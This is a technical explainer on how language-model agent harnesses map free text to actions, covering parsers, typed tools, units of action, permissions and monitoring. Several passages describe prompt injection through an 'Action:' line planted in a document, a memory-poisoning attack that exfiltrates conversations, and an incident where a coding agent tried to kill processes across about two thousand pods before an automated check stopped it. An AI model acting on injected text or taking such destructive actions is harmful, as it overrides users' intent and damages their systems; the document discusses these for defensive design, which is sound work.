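# Defining an action space for language model agents that act through free text

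## How a language model's text becomes an action

A language model agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task step by step, for example by searching a website, editing a file or sending a message. The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, reads that text, carries out any action it specifies and returns the result to the model as more text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

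An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. In a board game, the rules define this set. A language model can write any text, so the people who build, train or check the agent have to decide which texts count as which actions. Permission rules, monitoring software, reward functions and mathematical proofs all depend on that decision.

### The agent loop

For example, a user might ask an office agent to remove duplicate files from a reports folder and email a summary to the finance team. Of the three files in the folder, `q3.pdf` and `q3-copy.pdf` have identical contents, and `q3-final.pdf` contains a corrected table. The harness offers the model three functions. `list_files` returns the name and checksum of each file in a folder, `delete_file` removes one file, and `send_email` sends a message. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and for practical purposes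 two files have the same checksum only if their contents match.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the office agent would follow the same steps. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each function. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. That text either answers the user or requests a tool call, in which the harness runs a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the harness appends the function's output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool call.

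The office agent might go through the loop four times. Its first output requests `list_files` for the reports folder, and the harness appends three file names and their checksums to the prompt. The model then requests the deletion of `q3-copy.pdf`, and after the harness confirms the deletion, it requests an email to the finance team. Its last output is a sentence telling the user that the work is finished.

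The loop needs little code. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has roughly 100 lines of Python. One function queries the model, another passes each requested command to the operating system and records the output, and a loop repeats these two steps until the model exits.

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that a model can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send it. A program can therefore still refuse the model's request before the tool runs.

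Even a structured tool call begins as a string of tokens. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, a call consists of a header naming the function, a marker for the data format, the arguments, and a final marker. At the final marker, the software stops generating text and runs the function. The result comes back as another message in the same format. Developers who use a model through a commercial interface seldom see these markers, because the provider's software has already converted the call into a structured record.

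### Observations, turns, effects and policies

An observation is whatever the model receives back, such as a folder listing, an error message or a user's answer. A turn is everything the model writes between one observation and the next, and it may contain several tool calls. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, counts turns similarly, as passes through the loop, so the office agent takes four. Bolin uses the word for everything from the user's message to the final reply, which would make the same session a single turn. The difference matters when someone limits the number of turns. A cap of two turns in Anthropic's sense would stop the office agent after the deletion and before the email.

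An effect is a change outside the model. Deleting a file and sending a message are effects, whereas listing a folder only brings in information. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division of an agent's action space into text for somebody to read, which leaves the environment unchanged, and actions that fetch information or change something. Where a piece of text belongs in this division depends on where it is sent. A summary changes nothing as a closing reply to the user, but emailing the same summary to the finance team is an effect.

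Researchers usually describe step-by-step choice of this kind as a Markov decision process. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives a version for language agents in which S is the set of possible states, such as the contents of a webpage or the output of a tool, and A is the action space. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R scores actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and ρ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The policy π, the agent's rule for choosing, assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. After reading the folder listing, the office agent might have a probability of 0.9 of deleting `q3-copy.pdf` and 0.02 of deleting `q3-final.pdf`.

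An agent seldom sees the full state. The office agent sees names and checksums, but it cannot see that a colleague has one of the files open. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a partially observable process, in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, a system for training agents that operate phone apps, leave the state out of their general definition. They start from the history, the sequence of observations and actions so far:

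h_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_t)

An agent maps a history to probabilities over actions, and an environment maps a history and an action to probabilities over the next observation. This definition also requires the set of actions to be finite, which is only technically true of text.

### Why raw text cannot serve as the list of actions

By default, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) puts it, a language model's action space at each step is its entire vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is a manageable list. But the choices multiply, and for strings of 20 tokens, about the length of one sentence, there are

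100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

possibilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, do the same sum for a vocabulary of 50,000 and arrive at about 9.5 × 10⁹³. Nobody can write a rule for each of these strings, and a monitor would hardly ever see the same one twice.

The similarity of two texts is a poor guide to the similarity of their actions, and this is a bigger difficulty than the number of possible texts. Most differences in wording don't matter. "I will delete the duplicate q3-copy.pdf" and "Removing q3-copy.pdf, which has the same contents as q3.pdf" lead to the same deletion. But some tiny differences matter a great deal. If "final" replaced "copy" in either sentence, the finance team would lose the corrected table. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a toy customer-support agent that has four candidate next tokens, each naming a different action. Looking up the order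 has a probability of about 64 percent, escalating the case 20 percent, asking for clarification 14 percent and denying the request 2 percent. One random draw determines which action the agent takes.

The meaning of a text also depends on the environment. *Reflect-RL* (2024), an early work on training language models to act, gives the example of "go to cabinet 10", which is valid in one task but invalid in another that has no cabinet 10. The result can be worse than an error message. In the reports folder, deleting `q3-copy.pdf` removes a duplicate as long as `q3.pdf` is still there. If a colleague has since moved `q3.pdf`, the same command deletes the only copy left in the folder.

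### The text-to-action mapping

What connects the two sides is a text-to-action mapping, a function that takes a text and the current state and returns either an action or a refusal:

m : V* × S → A ∪ {refuse}

V* is the set of all finite token sequences. Published definitions are often narrower. Beechey and colleagues stress that the generated text "is not the environment action itself", and define a parser that maps a token sequence to an action. Hydari and Iqbal also write the action as the parsed output. Neither formula includes the state or a refusal, so another part of the system has to supply them.

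*MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, converts text into actions in stages. Its harness parses the model's output and replaces malformed text with an invalid-action marker. The environment then checks each parsed move against the puzzle's rules. An illegal move leaves the puzzle unchanged and uses up a step. *InquiTree* (2026), which tests agents on scientific inquiry, rejects unsuitable text as part of matching it to an action. Its software converts the agent's free text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and compares it with embeddings of the options available at that point. It accepts the closest option only if the similarity reaches a threshold; otherwise the agent stays where it is.

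Refusals are necessary because text can fail to name an action in several ways. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), which turned written plans into steps for a simulated household robot, lists three: the text may not follow the expected format, may use words the environment does not recognise, or may be ambiguous, as when "open TV" should be "switch on TV". Output can also stop partway through an action. Pi, another of the coding harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues discuss, runs none of the tool calls in a message that hit the length limit, because incomplete arguments can still pass validation.

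Some mappings produce an action from any text, even when the text doesn't name a legal one. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a function that searches the model's output for the keyword "action" followed by a legal move. If it finds none, it picks a legal move at random so that training can continue. In blackjack, one of the paper's test tasks, a random move can lose at most one hand, but in the reports folder the same rule could turn a garbled sentence into the deletion of an arbitrary file.

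The feedback a model receives after a refused action also varies. By default, *MindTopo* shows the model only the unchanged puzzle, without a reason. Anthropic's toolkit returns a rejection message as the result of the call. The model receives this message like any other observation, and typically responds by trying another approach or reporting that it could not proceed.

Because many texts lead to the same action, the probability of an action is a sum over all of them:

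π(a | s) = Σ P(y | s), over every text y with m(y, s) = a

P(y | s) is the probability that the model writes the text y given s. The probability of an action is the sum of P(y | s) over every text y that produces that action. With 10¹⁰⁰ candidate strings, nobody can compute this sum directly, so it has to be estimated.

Systems map text to actions in three main ways, and many combine them. In parsing, the harness searches free text for a pattern and extracts a command. With typed tools, the builder first declares each function's name, arguments and argument types in a machine-readable schema, and the model fills in a call. Semantic clustering treats texts or tool calls that mean or do the same thing as one action. With any of these methods, the builder must also decide what counts as a single action, which could be a token, a whole turn, a tool call or an effect.

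### What permissions, monitoring, rewards and proofs require

Enforcing a permission rule requires identifying the exact action before it runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) assigns enforcement to a reference monitor, a trusted component that allows or refuses each requested action, and does not count a prohibited action as a violation if the monitor blocks it in time. A mapping that gives only an 80 percent probability that the target is a duplicate is of little use, because the monitor must either allow or block the deletion. Checking a rule such as "delete a file only if another file in the folder has the same checksum" also requires the file's exact path and the folder's current contents. Because the paper treats the model as an untrusted component, the mapping must also be correct for text that an attacker has influenced.

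A monitor, by contrast, has to count actions, so it needs a way to tell when two are the same. Barbaste and colleagues found several harnesses that look for agents stuck in a loop by counting repeated actions. Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls. OpenCode prompts the user for a decision after three calls that match byte for byte. Hermes compares the tool's name and its arguments in sorted order, so reordering the arguments does not hide a repetition. These comparisons are strict. None would register a repeat if the office agent retried a failing email with one comma changed each time. A looser comparison that treated every call to `delete_file` as the same action would make an agent look stuck when it was correctly removing five different duplicates.

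In training, the mapping determines which parts of the output can be credited for a reward. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for sending the finance team a correct summary. Its output was hundreds of tokens long, most of them reasoning that nobody outside the harness will read. Beechey and colleagues consider it "inevitably detrimental" in long interactions to give every token the same share of the credit. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Zhai and colleagues found that the reasoning had an average log-probability of −20.3, while the words naming the action had one of −0.4. A probability computed over the whole output therefore depends much more on how the model phrased its reasoning than on what it did. They scaled down the reasoning's contribution to this probability, although removing it almost entirely also hurt performance.

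A proof needs a precisely defined set of events because it makes a claim about every possible trace, meaning every ordered record of actions and their results. For example, the claim might be that the office agent never sends an email before it has listed the folder. With three functions and a fixed rule for recognising each call, this claim has an exact meaning, and a harness can make it true by rejecting early calls to `send_email`. If the builder then adds a fourth function that runs any command on the computer, the agent can also send email through that function. The theorem about `send_email` remains correct, but the finance team can still receive an email that it does not cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise states that its guarantees hold only if the trusted components check every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them.

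## Deciding what counts as one action

Suppose the builder adds a fourth function, `run_code`, which executes any program the model writes. The reports folder now holds 100 files, 42 of which are duplicates. The office agent writes one script that lists the folder, reads every file to compute its checksum, deletes the 42 duplicates and emails the finance team. The script reaches the harness as one tool call in one turn but causes 43 effects, so the agent has taken one action or 43, depending on what the builder counts.

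With the three original functions, the same work would take one call to `list_files`, 42 to `delete_file` and one to `send_email`. The table compares the two approaches. It leaves out the closing reply and assumes 200 tokens for the script and 35 for each typed call.

| Unit | One script | Three typed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 200 | 1,540 |
| Tool call | 1 | 44 |
| Turn | 1 | 3 to 44 |
| Block of code | 1 | 0 |
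| External effect | 43 | 43 |
| Completed task | 1 | 1 |

The typed route takes three turns if the model requests all the deletions together, and 44 if it waits for the result of each one. Only the effects and the completed task are the same on both routes, so a limit stated in any other unit can miss its purpose. If the builder caps the agent at ten tool calls, the typed route stops after nine deletions, but the script can still delete all 42 files and send the email in one call.

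### Units from the token to the task

People who train models often count tokens, because the model chooses one token at a time. In *GEAR* (2026), a training method for agents, the action is simply the next token. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) treats every generated token that influences later computation as a decision, and measures the length of a run as

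H_eff = Σ |a_t|

where |a_t| is the number of tokens the agent writes at step t. This is a sensible measure of cost. But no single token in the office agent's script deletes anything, and a token count gives a comment in the script the same weight as the name of a file.

For a tool call, *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a recipe for training agents, gives a formal definition:

A_tool = {(f, args) : f ∈ F, args ∈ Dom(f)}

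F is the set of available functions, and Dom(f) contains the arguments that f accepts. *Eta Given Delta* (2026), which measures how useful tools are, defines a tool call as a request paired with its output. If the office agent lists the folder before and after a deletion, it makes the same call twice if a call is only a function and its arguments, but two different calls if the output is included.

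Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the tool call as its unit because the company could not reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample does not show how calls combine into longer sequences, and it overrepresents agents that make many calls. The office agent, for example, would be 44 times as likely to appear in it if the agent used typed functions. The 0.8 percent is also not the share of effects that are irreversible, since one call can contain 43 irreversible effects.

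A training method can also use two units at once. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, nests tokens within turns. Treating a turn with many tool calls as one action hides partial failures, such as a server rejecting the twentieth of 42 deletions. Turns also vary widely in size, especially when a turn includes everything the agent does until it stops, as in Anthropic's study of autonomy. The median turn in that study lasted about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

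A block of code can replace several turns. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares two agents on the same robot task. The agent with separate tools needed 17 turns, 33 camera images and 816,000 tokens. The agent that wrote code needed 6 turns, 5 images and 156,000 tokens, partly because it looked less often. For example, it closed the gripper and lifted the bowl in one block, and checked its grasp only in the next. Anyone supervising it turn by turn would also have had fewer chances to step in.

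The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games without instructions, counts only commands that affect the state of the game. It doesn't count tool calls, reasoning steps or retries inside the model, so people and machines can be compared by their number of moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the score falls with the square of that number, so exploratory moves lower it sharply while computation has no effect on it. An agent that simulated a million games before its first move could score the same as one that saw the solution immediately. Counting effects has a different drawback for a security monitor, because twenty blocked attempts to delete a protected file would count as zero actions even though the monitor's operator would want to know about them.

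The largest common unit is the whole task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Some researchers also treat an entire interaction as one action during training. In *GEM*, a collection of training environments, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) object that this removes credit for individual turns and the incentive to finish quickly. Counting the whole task as one action also hides the steps the agent took. For example, an office agent that sends a good summary but deletes the corrected table along the way would still count as having completed the task.

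### Three published definitions

Zhang and colleagues write their division between text and actions as a union of two sets:

A_agent = A_text ∪ A_action

They define A_action recursively, so one of its elements can itself be a sequence (a₁, …, a_k) of simpler actions. Deleting `q3-copy.pdf` is one element, and so is running the script that makes 42 deletions and sends one email. A training algorithm can then treat short and long actions the same way, but under this definition it is equally correct to count the script as one action or as 43. *Klear-AgentForge* makes a similar division, but its text half contains every possible token sequence, including the text of every tool call. The two halves therefore overlap, and only the text-to-action mapping determines which half an output belongs to.

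An insurer needs a narrower definition. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to insure agents one action at a time, and rejects tokens as the unit. Chen divides the state of the environment into an internal part and an external part, s_ext, which contains whatever the insurance contract lists, such as databases, payments and messages to third parties. An action a bears a side effect if it changes the probabilities of the next external state in comparison with doing nothing,

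P(s′_ext | do(a)) ≠ P(s′_ext | do(nothing))

and if the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change by itself, within limits of time and cost that the contract sets. The notation do(a) means that a is made to happen, whatever the agent would otherwise have chosen.

Listing the folder has no side effect in this sense. Deleting a file has one if the server erases files immediately. If the server moves them to a recycle bin from which the agent can restore them, the deletions have no side effects, and the script's only side effect is sending the email. The count depends on how the server is configured, so nobody can work it out from the script alone. Repeating a deletion also has no side effect, because the file is already gone and the result is the same as doing nothing.

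*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes every interface through which the agent accesses or affects protected resources, so reading counts as an action. The script makes one listing, 100 reads, 42 deletions and one transmission, for a total of 144 accesses. Anyone worried about confidentiality needs this wider definition, because the agent can leak a salary figure through the email only if it has read the figure first.

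### Does thinking or speaking count?

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing agents, treats reasoning as an internal action that reads and rewrites the agent's working memory. External actions interact with people, websites or machines. Chen excludes reasoning altogether. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, left it out because adding reasoning text to actions and observations did not improve their predictions of whether a run would succeed. Using only actions and observations, simple classifiers separated successes from failures with a score of up to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This finding concerns success on three benchmarks, and monitoring for an intention to deceive might still require the reasoning.

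A permission system has nothing to block while the agent is only thinking, but it does once the agent saves its thoughts. The 2023 framework classes writing to long-term memory as an internal action, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts lasting changes to stored state among the accesses that a system should control. The security view seems right here because, in an attack the paper describes, a planted entry in ChatGPT's saved memories could make its Mac app send a user's later conversations to an attacker.

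Speech is harder to place. Dongre, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ReSpAct*, extend the set of task actions A with the space of language L:

Â = A ∪ L, with U ⊂ L

U contains what the agent says to the user, and the rest of L is for thinking. In the simulated household ALFWorld, a thought receives only the reply "OK", while speaking to the user brings back new information. For example, one agent asks where to look for a tomato and learns that the user has thrown one in the garbage can. Agents that could speak succeeded 6 percentage points more often in ALFWorld than agents that could only think and act, and 4 points more often in a simulated online shop.

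These results are a good reason to include speech in the action space for training, but they don't show that every message needs a permission check. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) counts even the final response as an action, because it ends the task. Chen's list of external components suggests a more selective rule, under which a message to a third party counts and a message to the agent's own user does not. The email to the finance team would need permission, and a question to the user would not. Questions that ask for approval should be an exception, and the harness should at least keep a record of them. If the office agent asks "May I also delete the old versions?" without mentioning that one of them is the only copy, a yes from the user authorises a loss that the user never considered.

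### The same text in a changed state

The meaning of a command can change between the moment the agent chooses it and the moment it runs. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an example from the Forbes homepage. A browser agent picks a place to click, an advertisement loads over that place while the model is still working, and the click opens the advertisement. They write Bind(a, s) for the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

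s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

where s_c is the state the agent observed and s_u the state in which the action runs. The problem was widespread among the ten open-source browser agents they tested. As a remedy, they have software check the page for relevant changes just before each action, which shortens the exposed interval from seconds to around a tenth of a second.

Read literally, this condition doesn't cover the earlier case in which a colleague moves `q3.pdf`. The name `q3-copy.pdf` still refers to the same file, but that file is no longer a duplicate. To decide whether two commands are the same action, the builder has to compare both their targets and the facts that justified them.

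Approvals can become outdated in the same way. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) warns that an approval may cover an earlier object than the one the agent finally acts on. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes attaching a version number to the information behind an approval. If that information changes, the version advances, and the software that enforces permissions must reject the old approval. Under this scheme, permission to delete `q3-copy.pdf` from the reports folder would lapse as soon as somebody moved `q3.pdf`.

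A larger unit can also help. A `delete_if_duplicate` function that compares the checksums and deletes the file in one step would leave a colleague far less time to interfere. *Mind the Gap* (2025) attributes the flaw to the time gap between an agent's successive actions and tests fusing tools to close it. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), fused tools, rewritten prompts and state monitoring together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12 to 8 percent. That gain is modest, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of it came from fusing the tools.

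### Testing a candidate unit

Before adopting a unit of action, the builder can ask whether software can stop one instance before it takes effect. If an agent writes a script that deletes many files, the harness can refuse the whole script, but once the script is running, it cannot prevent the twentieth deletion unless a sandbox checks each request to the file system. A stopped action can also be replaced with a safer one. Chen pairs each risky action with a safe default that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

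Someone must also be able to state the action's effect before it runs. This is easy for `delete_file("q3-copy.pdf")`, but nobody knows which files the script will delete until it has read the folder.

Even a known effect can be described in several ways, and philosophers disagree about how many actions those descriptions refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry recounts Donald Davidson's example of flipping a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with three descriptions, intentional only under the first two. Alvin Goldman counted separate acts. According to the seminar notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), one argument for Goldman's view is that a person turns on the light by flipping the switch and not the other way round, so the two acts cannot be identical. An argument for Davidson's view is that Goldman's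 method produces absurdly many acts.

An agent builder can use Davidson's approach for counting actions and Goldman's for permission rules. Running the script, tidying the folder and destroying the corrected table should count as one action toward any limit. But a user who approves "tidy the folder" has not approved "destroy the corrected table", even if both describe the same event, so the system should check each description that appears in a rule.

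Finally, two instances of the unit must be comparable, or nobody can count repetitions or set a limit. Typed calls are easy to compare by name and arguments, but scripts are harder, since two with no line in common may delete the same 42 files. A typed call with a single effect, such as `delete_file`, meets all three requirements without extra tooling. Effects in general can meet them too, but only where a sandbox can intercept each one.

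### Too coarse and too fine

If the harness asks for approval once per tool call, a single yes covers all 42 deletions. If the script mistakenly matches files by the first letters of their names, the files it deletes include `q3-final.pdf`, whose name appears nowhere in the text the user approved. Coarse permissions can cover far more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which its coding agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs). The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check on individual commands stopped it, but permission for the whole session would have let it continue.

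Asking for approval 42 times is not much safer. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers caught it. They blocked about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A user would probably approve `q3-final.pdf` if it came up as the forty-first request. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. The contrast suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't prove that larger units make reviewers more careful, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

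Useful rules are impossible to write at the level of tokens. A rule against the string "q3-final" would block the sentence "I will leave q3-final.pdf alone", but it would allow a script that deletes every file older than a week, because the script does not contain the string.

A builder can avoid both extremes by using one unit for approval and another for enforcement. The harness could show the user a single request listing the 42 files with their checksums, and the sandbox could then check each deletion against the approved list. The user makes one decision, and the sandbox blocks the mistaken script when it tries to delete a file that isn't on the list.

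Limits on the total amount of damage call for a measure that doesn't depend on how the agent divides its work. Chen charges each action for the increase it causes in a function Φ of the running total E:

charge = Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

In the sum of these charges, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the final and initial values of Φ. Take Φ(E) = E², where E is the number of files deleted. The charge for deleting 42 files at once is 42² = 1,764. Deleting them one at a time adds up to the same charge, 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 83 = 1,764. This holds only while the running total continues. If the agent deletes 21 files, opens a new session that resets the total to zero, and deletes the other 21, the charge is 2 × 21² = 882, half as much for the same damage. Chen therefore recommends totals that run over a rolling period and combine the activity of all agents under common control.

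## Reading actions out of free text with a parser

An early and still common way to get actions from a language model is to ask for them in a fixed format and search the output for that format. The builder chooses a marker, such as a line beginning with "Action:", and instructs the model to write each command after it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt for ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Under this prompt, the model writes a "Thought:" line, then an "Action:" line with a tool's name and arguments, and then receives an observation. According to *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), builders widely used such plain-text formats before function calling became a standard part of model interfaces.

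### From marker to action

In a format of this kind, the office agent might write:

```
Thought: q3-copy.pdf has the same checksum as q3.pdf.
Action: delete_file
Args: {"path": "q3-copy.pdf"}
```

The harness finds the marker, then extracts the function's name and its arguments. It checks the name against the list of available functions, and the arguments against what that function accepts. If both checks succeed, it runs the function; otherwise, it returns an error.

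KodeAgent, an open-source agent framework, extracts the action name and arguments with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. One pattern matches "Action:" in upper or lower case and captures the next word. Another captures everything from the opening brace after "Args:" to the first closing brace that follows. Both patterns can fail when applied to a whole reply without further checks. Suppose the agent's thought includes "a risky action: delete_file", and its real command is `list_files` with the path `reports`. The first match is in the thought, so the harness could combine `delete_file` with the path `reports` and try to delete the folder. The second pattern cuts off nested arguments, because the first closing brace may belong to an inner pair.

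An attacker can exploit the same weakness by putting a line that begins with "Action:" in a document in the folder. If the model quotes that line while reasoning, a lenient parser will treat it as a command. Stricter formats reduce this risk. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of data formats for agents, has the model reason freely, write TOOL_CALL on its own line, and then write a single call, which the software parses strictly. *GPTNT* (2026), a test of cooperation between agents, puts reasoning and action in separate tags and requires the reasoning to come first, because a model writes its tokens in order and any reasoning after the action can only justify a choice already made. Rejecting any reply with two action markers would also help, but it would block some harmless replies.

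Mini-SWE-Agent, the 100-line harness from earlier, has used a code block as its marker. The prompt quoted in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) requires exactly one block containing one shell command, or several joined by connectors. According to the agent's page on PyPI, the index of Python software, it can run with any model because it doesn't need a tool-calling interface, and it scores above 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair.

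Built-in tool calling still needs a parser, because the provider's software has to find the call in the model's tokens. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the model Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. At first, vLLM parsed only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls. Most failures came from prompts that lacked the marker opening the model's turn, but the parser was also too strict. It expected identifiers such as `functions.search:2` and discarded an otherwise valid call when the model wrote `search:2`. Fixing the prompt format raised the number of successful calls to roughly 1,000.

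### Text adventures and the search for valid commands

Text adventure games raised the problem of reading commands long before language models existed. In *Zork*, which dates from 1977, the player types commands such as "open case", and the game's parser recognises only some of them. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, introduced Jericho, software that connects learning agents to such games. They calculated that an agent choosing four words from a vocabulary of 700 faces

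700⁴ ≈ 240 billion

possible commands. Perhaps 100 million of these might parse, and only about a hundred might change anything at a given point in the game.

Jericho reduces the number with templates, which are commands with up to two blanks, such as "put _ in _". A typical game has about 200 templates, so there are at most

200 × 700² = 98 million

ways to choose a template and fill it in. That is about 2,450 times fewer than before. *Zork I*, with 237 templates and 697 words, has about 115 million. In the template notation of Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, an entry such as [carry/take] lists aliases, so two wordings count as one action.

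Jericho finds the commands that work at a given moment by trial. It saves the game, identifies the objects the player can interact with, and fills each template with every combination of those objects. It runs each resulting command, adds it to the list of valid actions if the game's internal tree of objects and locations has changed, and then restores the saved game. With ten objects nearby, this takes at most 200 × 10² = 20,000 trials. The method occasionally misses a valid action that changes only a variable outside the tree.

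Choosing from the list helped. Across 32 games, an agent that did so earned on average 10.7 percent of the possible score, while one that assembled its own commands from templates and used the list only as a training aid earned 6.1 percent. The two agents also learned in different ways, so the list may not account for the whole difference.

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, give this idea of validity a formal definition. An action a is admissible in state s if the game can parse it and

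T(s, a) ≠ s

where T(s, a) is the state that follows. This is a poor definition of an acceptable action outside a game. `list_files` would fail the test because it changes nothing, even though the office agent cannot work without it. Deleting the corrected table would pass.

Save-and-restore testing is also rarely possible in real deployments. To find out whether `send_email` works, the harness would have to send an email, and restoring its own saved state would not remove the message from the finance team's inboxes. It could test deletions on a copy of the reports folder, but it usually has no copy of other people's computers or of an outside company's servers. It also has no complete tree of objects to compare before and after an action. Yao and colleagues warn that the test may be unavailable even for games outside Jericho, because it needs access to the simulator's internal state.

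They instead had a language model propose commands. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, on transcripts of people playing other games, and had it generate 30 candidate commands for each state. A second program learned from the game's score which candidate to choose. This raised the average score by 69 percent over the previous best method, and on 8 of 28 games it beat agents that had access to Jericho's list. Researchers have since dropped the candidate list as well. In *Playing With AI* (2026), general-purpose models play *Zork* by writing commands directly, and the game's parser still determines which ones are valid. The basic prompt tells the models little more than to reply only with valid commands.

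### Plain text against JSON

Some researchers argue that strict formats make models worse at choosing tools. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) replaced JSON, the structured notation that most tool-calling interfaces use, with a list in plain words. They prompt the model to think and then name every available tool, each followed by YES or NO. A simple parser reads the list, and the software runs the tools marked YES.

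They compared this method with built-in tool calling on ten models, in two simulated settings: customer service for a music venue and mental health support. Each setting had 16 user messages. With two methods, two versions of the prompt and five repetitions, this made

2 × 2 × 16 × 2 × 5 = 640

trials per model and 6,400 in all. A trial succeeded only if the model selected exactly the right set of tools. Average accuracy rose from 69.1 percent with JSON to 87.5 percent with the list, a gain of 18.4 percentage points. Models with downloadable weights gained 26.1 points and closed models 10.6.

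However, the experiment changed more than the format. The list made the model consider every tool by name, and its prompt asked the model only to select tools, leaving the reply to the user for a later step. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from dropping JSON. The trials were also single turns with tools that took no arguments. In the reports folder, a YES beside `delete_file` would not specify which file to delete.

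Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with their own code on 14 models, using the same settings and messages. Over 8,560 trials, accuracy was 62.3 percent with the list and 47.4 percent with JSON, a gain of 14.9 points. The JSON figure includes a correction that counts a condition as 0 percent if at least 70 of its 80 trials ended in errors. Without the correction, JSON accuracy would be 51.9 percent.

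The averages of the two studies look similar, but their results for individual models do not. The table shows the percentage of correct trials for five models that appear in both.

| Model | List, 2025 study | JSON, 2025 study | List, replication | JSON, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94 | 85 | 62 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 78 | 90 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 83 | 48 | 82 |
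| GPT-5 | 92 | 86 | 82 | 80 |
| Kimi K2 | 90 | 40 | 67 | 68 |

Kimi K2 had the largest gain in the original study and none in the replication. Claude Sonnet 4's JSON score fell from 85 to 19 percent, which Somma and colleagues suggest may depend on how the software connected to the model. Faults like those vLLM's engineer found could produce such differences. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2, also warns in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the model's performance is inconsistent across hosting companies. Some of the low JSON scores may therefore reflect the hosting software rather than the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures in the replication are also based on incomplete data.

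Two models account for most of the errors in the replication. Of 755 errors with JSON, 320 came from Mistral 7B, which has no built-in tool calling, and 307 from a Qwen model. Without these two and Claude Sonnet 4, the average gain across the remaining eleven models is only about 5 points.

This evidence does not show that the advantage carries over to current frontier models. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and in the replication the list gave GPT-5 almost no advantage and made Gemini 2.5 Pro perform much worse. The closest evidence on newer models is *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which includes GPT-5.6 but compares JSON with program code rather than with plain words. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that ReAct agents and tool-calling agents used a similar mix of actions, so the format may have little influence on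 what an agent tries to do. A YES/NO list is still a reasonable choice for a model or host that lacks reliable tool calling, if the tools need no arguments.

### When the text does not parse

A harness that parses free text will eventually receive output that does not fit the format. It can then stop, ask the model again, parse the output more leniently or substitute a default action.

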